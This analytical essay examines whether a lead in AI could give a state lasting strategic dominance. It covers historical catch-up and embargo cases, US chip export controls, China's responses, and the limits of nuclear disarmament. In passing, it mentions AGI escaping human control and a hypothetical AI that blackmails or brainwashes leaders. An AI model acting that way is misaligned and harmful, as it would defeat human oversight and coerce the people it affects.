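*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them is now almost as hard as inventing them. A modern aircraft combines thousands of parts that affect one another. Much of the knowledge needed to make them work together, such as which small faults matter, comes from engineers' and factory workers' years of experience, and a spy can't get it by stealing drawings. The paper therefore disputes the assumption, held by many scholars, that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader has already paid to invent.

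"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares Germany's response to Dreadnought with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. The F-4 fighter of the late 1950s ran on about a thousand lines of code, while the F-22, which entered service in 2005, needed about 1.7 million. Chinese hackers had stolen a great deal of American aircraft data, yet the first J-20 stealth fighters used Russian engines because China could not make good enough ones.

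Two cases are too few to isolate the effect of complexity, and some of the difference between three years and 33 may be due to where the followers started. Germany in 1906 had one of the world's best steel industries, while China in the 1990s was still poor and had never built an advanced fighter engine. China has since fitted the J-20 with its own engines and shown a second stealth fighter, and in December 2024 it flew prototypes of a newer generation. A country may need decades to learn to build its first stealth fighter but far less time to build the next.

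Complexity also seems to matter less when a follower can learn from a finished product by using it. Chinese AI companies have kept the measured gap between their models and the best American ones to months by training on the answers of stronger models.

### Spread through an economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines how technology changes the balance of economic power, concentrating on general-purpose technologies that improve many industries, such as electricity and computers. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely benefits most, even if another country invented it or has the most advanced firms.

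In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most scientific industries of the time. The United States still became the largest economic power, and Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could adapt new machines to each factory's needs. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but it spread computers through its economy more slowly than the United States and did not overtake it.

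Ding has applied the same test to China. In his analysis of the 2020 Global Innovation Index, China's average rank was about 14th on measures of its capacity to innovate, but about 47th on measures of its capacity to spread innovations. If he is right, most comparisons of China and the United States exaggerate China's strength by looking at its best laboratories and companies. But the United States has abundant resources and a much larger economy than Germany or Japan ever had, so his historical cases also have other explanations.

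Ding's process takes decades, so it cannot help a government that fears a rival will use a new weapon within a year. A state worried about its share of the world economy in 2050 has more time to catch up than one worried about surviving the next crisis.

### Working around a lead

A weaker state can sometimes compete without matching the leader's best weapon. *The Race with No Finish Line* treats competition between a dominant state and its challenger as asymmetric, with the dominant state trying to keep its position while the challenger focuses its limited resources. In 1914 Britain needed control of the seas to feed itself, but Germany could do Britain great harm just by sinking merchant ships.

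Germany's expensive battle fleet fought the main British fleet only once, at Jutland in 1916, and did not break the British blockade. Its much cheaper submarines came closer to winning the war. In April 1917 they and other German forces sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and British leaders feared they would have to make peace. Britain then began escorting merchant ships in convoys, and losses fell. The submarine campaign also helped to bring the United States into the war, so this way of working around Britain's naval lead did Germany more harm than good.

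### Soviet answers to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to investigate ways to destroy missiles in flight, including lasers, interceptors and other weapons, many of them based in space. If it had worked, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of devastating retaliation.

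Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of an official who worked on the defence industry. In 1985 the Soviet government approved a very large set of projects, including its own missile defences and space weapons. Soviet designers had wanted many of these projects before Reagan's speech. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a mock-up of a laser battle station weighing about 80 tons, but it turned the wrong way and fell into the Pacific.

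Soviet scientists had meanwhile advised the government to adopt much cheaper countermeasures. Missiles could burn out sooner, leaving less time to hit them while their engines were hot and easy to see. They could also carry decoys, or the Soviet Union could attack the satellites on which the defence depended. Paul Nitze, by then an adviser to Reagan, had accepted much of this logic in 1985 when he argued that a defence was worth deploying only if adding to it was cheaper than overcoming it.

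Some of Reagan's supporters credit SDI with forcing Soviet concessions or even bankrupting the Soviet Union. The timing of Soviet diplomacy does not support this well, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev became more flexible as his advisers became less afraid of SDI. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he refused a sweeping agreement on nuclear weapons because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. In February 1987 he dropped this condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, soon after the physicist Andrei Sakharov had argued publicly that the defence would be easy to defeat. The United States spent about $30 billion on the programme over its first decade and never deployed a shield.

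### Russian and Chinese answers to American missile defence

In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and began to build a smaller defence, mainly against North Korea. By the end of 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that could hit long-range missiles. The system has destroyed its target in roughly half of its tests. If each interceptor had a 50 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, and their failures were independent, four fired at the same warhead would destroy it about 94 per cent of the time.

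If the United States fires four interceptors at each warhead, 44 interceptors can engage only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 is about 49 per cent, and no interceptors would be left for a twelfth. A decoy that the defence could not tell from a warhead would also use up four interceptors. If each interceptor cost $80 million, the United States would need to spend $320 million on interceptors for every additional warhead or convincing decoy.

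Russia has about 1,500 warheads on deployed long-range forces, so a defence of this size could not protect the United States from a Russian attack. It could matter more if an American first strike had left Russia with only a few weapons. Russian officials have also worried that the system would grow. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. They included Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres as it approaches its target, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that would avoid defences against ballistic missiles.

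China had more reason to worry. In the early 2000s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach all of the United States, each with a single warhead. It has since put several warheads on some missiles and built more than 300 new silos. In 2021 it tested a glider that travelled part of the way around the world before descending. American estimates of its arsenal rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2024.

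Missile defence is one of several plausible causes of this build-up. China also fears that accurate American weapons could destroy its missiles on the ground, and a larger arsenal might discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. Russian arms designers, like their Soviet predecessors, had their own reasons for promoting new weapons. But the responses show that a state with nuclear weapons can, given time, preserve its ability to retaliate without matching the leader's defences. Soviet designers began work on gliders like Avangard in the 1980s in response to SDI, but Russia did not put the first ones into service until December 2019.

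## Denying a rival the means to catch up

A leader can try to prolong its lead without force by withholding the knowledge, materials or equipment its rivals need. After 1945 the United States kept its bomb designs secret even from Britain, whose scientists had helped develop them. In 1944 the two countries had also begun a secret effort to buy up the world's rich uranium ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo, but the Soviet Union still found enough ore for its own bomb.

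Denial works better at a chokepoint, a stage of production that only a few suppliers can carry out. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. A country can find new ore within a few years, but it may need decades to gain the experience needed to build such a machine.

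Denial also gives the target a reason to build its own supply. Suppose a country could buy 100 units of a technology this year, and its purchases would grow by 30 per cent a year. If a leader cuts it off, it can make only 40 units itself this year, but its output then grows by 60 per cent a year. The country gets fewer units each year for the first five years and more from the sixth. By the end of the eighth year, it has made more units in total than it would have bought. The leader gains if the contest is settled before the country's total catches up.

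The target may also conclude that its position will only get worse. In the models of war under decline, this belief makes a state prefer to fight now.

### The oil embargo of 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States in response, so that Japan needed an American licence for every purchase. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) explains that Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing, because he expected a complete cut-off to provoke an attack on the Indies. But officials led by Dean Acheson of the State Department refused every licence. Roosevelt found out in August and let the embargo stand, for reasons that remain unclear.

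Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. Its annual consumption rose from about 21 million barrels in 1931 to over 32 million in 1941, according to CIMSEC, an American maritime security forum. *The “Blood for Oil” Wars*, a chapter of a popular book on China, quotes an estimate that Japan had 50 million barrels left by September and that its navy was burning 2,900 an hour. At 32 million barrels a year, that stock would have lasted about 19 months. The navy alone, burning about 25 million barrels a year, could have used it up in two years.

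These figures roughly match what Japanese leaders were telling one another. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* reports that Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran economic planning, warned in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later Prime Minister Hideki Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

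Japan was also losing a naval race. Record puts Japan's fleet at 70 per cent of American tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected that share to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The decline came from the shipbuilding programme that Congress had approved in 1940, and it would have continued without the oil embargo. The embargo added a deadline, because Japan's navy could not fight once its fuel ran out.

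### How far the embargo caused the war

Record argues that the embargo drove Japan "into the logic of preventive war", but he also thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941, given Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Germany. Much of Morton's evidence suggests that the cause predated the embargo. The Japanese government adopted a programme of expansion into South-East Asia in 1936. Its army began training troops for the tropics in December 1940, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had his staff working on an attack on Pearl Harbor by January 1941. On 2 July, before the freeze, Japan's leaders resolved that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter them.

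But Japan had not yet decided to fight the United States. Few of its officers expected the move into southern Indochina to cause a war, and the navy had insisted that Japan use force only if its survival was at stake. The embargo met that condition. Even then, Nagano advised leaving the German alliance and reaching an agreement with Washington. *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky, 1994) quotes another admiral, Hoshina, who gave "the stoppage of oil imports" as the reason Japan went to war, though as an officer of a defeated navy he had reason to describe the war as necessary.

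Historians also disagree about what the Americans intended. Pash, in *The China Card*, contrasts Charles Beard, who accused Roosevelt of secretly manoeuvring Japan into war, with Herbert Feis, who stressed rigid diplomacy and bureaucratic infighting. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and followed from a policy, begun soon after the First World War, of keeping Japan dependent on American oil. If Lehmann is right, the embargo owed less to officials exceeding their orders than many historians believe. Roosevelt's repeated warnings about a full cut-off are hard to reconcile with a plan to impose one, but his decision to leave it in place fits such a plan more easily.

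The embargo probably did not create Japan's ambitions, but it strongly influenced when Japan acted on them. The American terms mattered as much as the loss of oil. Japan would have had to withdraw from Indochina and China to get the embargo lifted, and its leaders believed that withdrawal would end Japan's standing as a great power. They might have agreed to a smaller concession, or a partial embargo might have delayed their decision until Germany's prospects looked worse, but nobody can know.

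Conquering the Indies relieved Japan's oil shortage only briefly. American submarines sank the tankers carrying the oil home, and imports had stopped by April 1945.

### Four decades of CoCom

In 1950 the United States and its European allies began to coordinate their limits on trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Japan joined in 1952. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members had to agree unanimously on what to control. The Europeans wanted more trade with the bloc than the Americans did, and they secured large cuts to the list of controlled goods in 1954 and 1958. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994.

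Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967* (1968) found that the early embargo had little effect on Soviet growth or military strength. The Soviet Union could make most of the embargoed goods itself, and the embargo gave Eastern Europe another reason to depend on the Soviets. Later controls concentrated on computers, electronics and advanced machine tools, where the West had a much larger lead. In 1976, a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended that the government focus export controls less on finished products and more on design and manufacturing know-how.

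Soviet computing shows how hard it is to measure what the controls achieved. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, and the first copies appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered the originals. The Soviet Union remained years behind in computers and microelectronics until it collapsed. But it also made poor cars and clothes, which nobody had stopped it from importing or copying, so much of the lag may have come from how it ran its factories.

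Some companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg illegally supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines that could shape submarine propellers. American politicians blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the Soviet navy had begun quieting them before the machines arrived.

In 1987 a panel of the American National Academies supported export controls but concluded that they were too broad and poorly coordinated with allies. It estimated that they had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) argues that CoCom worked best when the United States kept to a short list of militarily important goods and followed the rules itself.

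CoCom did not provoke a war. The Soviet Union had its own oil and a nuclear arsenal, so it could survive without Western computers. The controls slowed its progress in some fields, whereas the oil embargo would have disabled an existing navy.

### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment used to make them. It has since changed the rules many times, and China has responded with restrictions of its own.

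| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| 2023 | Extends the controls to chips designed to fall just below the limits | Requires export licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Requires export licences for seven rare earths, after new American tariffs |
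| July to September 2025 | Allows the H20 again, for a share of the revenue | Discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips |
| October to December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the stronger H200 | Widens its rare-earth controls, then suspends the new ones |
| January 2026 | Begins to review H200 exports case by case | Restricts H200 imports in the following months |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips in other countries | Extends the suspension by two months and promises counter-measures |

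The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is two generations behind the company's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the American government set in January for sales to China. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and they faced a 25 per cent tariff on the way to China. The government was trying to earn money from Chinese demand while keeping China behind.

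Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier official guidance had left rented computing power outside the export rules. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, moved to close this gap. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

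The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

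The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If many of those customers are American, the rule will increase American computing power and limit China's.

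### China's own chips

Estimates of China's AI chip production vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. The estimates differ partly in whether they count chips assembled from foreign-made dies, the pieces of silicon inside the finished product. Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary, and it could assemble these into chips without being able to manufacture more dies itself.

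Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. On this estimate, China's output can grow quickly and still fall further behind.

China has nevertheless refused many of the American chips it was allowed to buy. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 each. On paper, an H200 does about a quarter more calculations per second than a 910C, so the chips in Hong Kong would have provided more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

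Limiting imports makes sense if China cares more about independence than about its position next year. The limits guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers and leave China less exposed if the United States reverses its policy again. China may also be holding out for better chips or a wider trade deal. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped the shipments, but did not explain why.

### Rare earths as a counter-threat

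China can use chokepoints too. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it restricted seven of them, including two used in magnets for missiles and electric cars, and exporters still need a licence for each sale. Wider controls in October 2025 added five more and, for the first time, covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, a method the United States had long used for chips.

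After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the wider controls for a year and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. The ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). By renewing the suspensions for only two months at a time, China can still threaten to reimpose the restrictions while the two governments negotiate.

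China faces the same trade-off with rare earths as the United States does with chips, because each threat to withhold them gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. China may still have gained more from its threats than it has lost so far, since the United States allowed sales of the H200 within weeks of the truce. But Nvidia had been lobbying for that permission for months, so the rare-earth threat was at most one cause.

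### Whether the controls widened the gap

Defenders of the controls cite Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less, and named computing power as a major constraint. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, argued in early 2025 that the controls would take years to have their full effect because companies keep using the chips they already own.

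An opinion article in The Cipher Brief takes the opposite view, arguing that the American lead in the best models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite the controls, and that the controls have done nothing to weaken China's advantage in putting AI to use. But most measurements put the gap at four to eight months, and the article provides no evidence of what the gap would have been without controls. It might have closed entirely.

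DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is also weaker evidence about the controls than many people thought. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. Smuggling makes the controls even harder to judge. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips to China in 2024.

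There is fairly strong evidence that the controls have reduced China's computing power, though some of the present shortage is China's own choice. The evidence that they have widened the gap between American and Chinese models is weaker, because published estimates show no steady increase since 2023. Chinese companies have made up for some of the missing chips by using efficient methods and training on the answers of American models. The controls may limit how many people can use Chinese models more than they limit how good the best one is, because running a model for each user also takes computing power.

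### A rival that is months behind

China has responded to being behind the United States in AI by building its own chips, copying models, renting and smuggling computing power, and threatening to withhold minerals. It has not attacked the companies or countries that supply the United States. This is evidence of how a state behind in AI behaves, and it fits the older record, in which most states that were behind a rival tried to catch up.

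One important weakness in the comparison with Japan in 1941 is that chips, unlike oil, can be used for years, so the controls slow the growth of China's AI but leave its existing systems running. China also has a nuclear arsenal, so a shortage of chips would not leave it defenceless. Japan seized the Indies for their oil, but China would not gain much by seizing Taiwan for its chip factories, which depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers and might never work again after an invasion.

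China's restraint so far does not show how it would respond to a much larger American lead. It is a few months behind, it can still buy or rent some of what it lacks, and its leaders have not behaved as if they expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage soon. If they came to believe that such an advantage was near, and that the controls were keeping them from matching it, they would have much more to lose by waiting.

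## Whether an AI lead could become a strategic monopoly

A lead of a few months in AI does not let the United States dictate to China. People who think such a lead could still grow into a strategic monopoly expect four things to happen in turn:

- AI takes over AI research, which turns a small lead into a large one.
- The leader uses its better AI to produce new weapons or explosive economic growth.
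- The weapons or the wealth let it overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.
- The advantage lasts, because rivals cannot steal or copy it and the leader keeps control of its own AI.

If each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening after the earlier ones, the chance of all four happening would be about 24 per cent. An argument with several uncertain steps is therefore weaker than it sounds. But a government might take a 24 per cent chance of being unable to resist a rival very seriously.

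### The case for a monopoly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to provide the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would also take over physical work, so the leading state could build the new weapons in enormous numbers while its economy grew by tens of per cent a year.

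His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defences, and the American-led coalition had little or no advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and similar technologies. If superintelligence produced decades of progress in a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

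Aschenbrenner expects this advantage to work against nuclear powers too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues have similar expectations of what the technology could do. Their list of possible "superweapons" includes sensors that make the ocean "transparent", a system that confuses an enemy with elaborate deceptions, and a missile shield that leaves the enemy unable to strike back. They consider superintelligence more dangerous than any single weapon because it could speed up all later military innovation. But they oppose any attempt at a monopoly, because they expect rivals to resist it and think the leader could easily lose control of what it builds.

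The Gulf War is good evidence that a force with better technology can destroy a large conventional army with few losses of its own, but it is weaker evidence about a lead in AI. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, were also necessary for such a one-sided result. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show what the same lead would have achieved against a nuclear-armed country.

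### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done entirely by AI. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the speed of a person. With 10,000 copies, the leader would have the equivalent of a million extra researchers. Even if the recursion made progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

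A million researchers would not make progress a million times faster, because they would have to share the same chips and wait for the same experiments. If AI did half the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast, and if it did 80 per cent instantly, five times as fast. AI can therefore take over a large share of research without dramatically speeding it up.

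This may be roughly what is happening. Anthropic keeps an index of how far AI has automated its research, and in 2026 it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The company is measuring itself, so the result deserves some caution, and the pace could have risen by half without doubling. The result is also weak evidence of what would happen near full automation, where raising the automated share of the work from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times.

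Once AI did all the research, whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Suppose every doubling of the total research done produces *r* doublings in the quality of AI software, and better software does research proportionally faster. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of total research takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer, so progress slows down. Nobody has measured *r* for a research process run entirely by AI, and a shortage of chips could slow progress even if *r* were high.

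Acceleration would also have to favour the leader. A follower that also automated its research would accelerate in the same way a few months later, and the gap would close again if progress eventually slowed. The leader would have to use its advantage before the gap closed, or prevent the follower from automating its research.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this competition between two economies. Apart from the effects of investment and use, a technological lead in the model tends to grow or shrink at a rate λ. Suppose the leader's technology is 65 per cent better than the follower's. If λ is 0.5, the leader's technology will be about 2.7 times as good as the follower's after 1.4 years and 7.4 times as good after 2.8 years. If λ is −0.3, the lead will fall to about 28 per cent after 2.3 years.

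The value of 0.5 is the highest that Sytsma considers, and it comes from a short calculation. AI software has recently improved at a rate equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it affects the overall quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result is

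λ ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which Sytsma rounds down. The share that stays with the leader is largely a guess. If it was a tenth instead of a quarter, λ would be only about 0.2.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for λ and the other unknowns. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth the two economies tended to converge. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's choice to draw λ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5. That choice meant about five-eighths of the simulations assumed from the start that a technological lead reinforces itself, and this group accounted for 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap. The model describes well what would follow if AI research reinforced itself in this way, but it cannot establish whether that will happen.

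### Turning better AI into power

A state could have much better AI and gain little from it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- It could increase economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
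- It could escape human control on a large scale.
- It could have wider political effects, at home and abroad.

Some of these could weaken the country that built it. CNAS also stresses that AGI brings geopolitical power only if it performs particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why expected shifts in power can lead to war, applies similar doubts to weapons in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but somebody would still have to design the factories, organise production and retrain the armed forces. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with different goals and information. Fearon does not think greater intelligence can remove their disagreements, because some are about who should gain or lose.

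Aschenbrenner would answer that robots can replace most of these people. But existing factories would have to build the first robots. If a country could initially make 1 per cent of the weapons it needed each year, reaching the full rate would take almost seven years if capacity doubled annually, or about 20 months if it doubled every three months. How fast factories can multiply may therefore matter more than how good the designs are.

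The enemy would also respond. Alex Weisiger, in an article for Perry World House, points to Ukraine, where each side has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. Any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the other's main target, so an army that relied on AI would need a constant supply of new machines. Weisiger also expects many of the benefits of fast decisions to arrive well before AGI, in which case a country with slightly weaker AI would already have most of them.

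His comparison with Ukraine fits a contest between roughly equal powers better than one between a superintelligence and everyone else. In Ukraine, each side can copy the other's ideas within months. If the leader could both design and build an entirely new kind of weapon every few weeks, an opposing army might never catch up.

Cyberattacks are the main exception to the limits on production, since software does not need a factory. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least briefly, if AI let it block every enemy intrusion while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors, but he does not know whether this is realistic. *The Path of Most Resistance*, another article from Perry World House, argues that AGI could produce strategic surprise only once its applications are part of a country's military capabilities. A cyberweapon could meet that condition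 much sooner than a fleet of new aircraft.

Explosive growth takes time, though it does not require weapons factories. In Sytsma's simulations, leaders whose technological advantage reinforced itself took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as their rivals. A few other leaders reached the same point more slowly without that advantage, mostly by spending their extra income on chips. This let them run more AI, learn from using it, and become richer still.

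Great wealth would let a leading state buy influence and dominate markets, but not necessarily dictate to a nuclear power. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the US population. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to protect it from a determined great power. North Korea's nuclear forces now make an invasion extremely dangerous, and would still do so if the American economy grew tenfold.

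### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The leader could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's weapons before launch or stopping them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible against a state that has organised its forces well.

A disarming strike would have to destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers and any hidden weapons. Better analysis might help find them, but the attack would still depend on huge numbers of sensors, missiles and other machines working as intended. Spare equipment could make up for some failures, but it would make the operation larger and more complicated.

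Fearon's more important point is that nobody could rehearse the attack. An engineer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time needs about 300 successful trials in a row. The leader could not carry out even one full trial. It could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions about the enemy that only a real attack could test. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

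AI also cannot predict some decisions. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose where to send a missile launcher, the enemy cannot know the result before the order goes out. A state can move its submarines and launchers at random in the same way.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist concludes that no physically possible computer could do the calculations needed for a disarming strike, and that the defender can make them harder with decoys and other deceptions, probably designed with AI. An attacker has to combine signals from satellites, radar, underwater microphones and other sensors, and work out which ones come from the same object. If three sensors each detect the same ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match their readings, and an eleventh object multiplies that number by 121.

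The mathematics alone does not settle the question, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, and most of the 13 trillion matches would be obviously wrong. Geist's argument is still strong, because an approximate answer may not be enough. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys. Sensors that classify 95 per cent of the objects correctly will miss five launchers, which could destroy five cities. The attacker could target all 1,000 objects instead, but it would need ten times as many weapons.

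An attacker who disabled the rival's command system with a cyberattack would not need to find every launcher. Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the rival's government. The defender can also isolate its nuclear systems from outside networks and confirm orders with random codes printed on paper. Weisiger claims that AGI could not reliably cross such an "air gap". But Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, reached isolated machines, probably on portable drives. Isolation makes an attack much harder, but it depends on everyone with access following the rules.

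A near-perfect defence looks even less likely, because it would have to cope with the same decoys and manoeuvring missiles that existing defences face. If AI could interfere with communications to a missile, the attacker could program the missile in advance to fly without them. A state that lost faith in its missiles could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory or release underwater drones near its ports. Fearon notes that Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

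Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also expect nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI. If they are right, a leader with far better conventional forces would still have to be careful. Fearon compares a major-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. On this account, an AI lead might help the leader seize disputed territory that its rival does not consider vital, but not the rival's capital.

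Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed if the defender changed nothing. But he expects defenders to respond by building more weapons or changing how they operate them, and he warns that some of these changes could be dangerous. For example, a missile that needs no instructions after launch is harder to disrupt, but nobody can call it back.

### How much time the defender would have

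Supporters of the monopoly argument can reply that Fearon and Geist assume limits on superintelligence, which nobody understands. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The next day, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, Leo Szilard read his remarks and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States had an atomic bomb. A superintelligence might find an equally unexpected way to disable nuclear weapons without finding every submarine.

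Fearon admits that he can offer no defence against an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and nuclear officers. He argues that if people may imagine any ability that physics allows, the possible threats are infinite and no one can sensibly prepare for them. This is a good objection to basing policy on a particular imaginary weapon, but it does not show that such weapons are impossible, and Rutherford's mistake is a reason not to be too confident that they are. However, Rutherford was wrong about what engineers could do, and some of Fearon's limits are much firmer, such as the impossibility of predicting a private coin toss without the necessary information.

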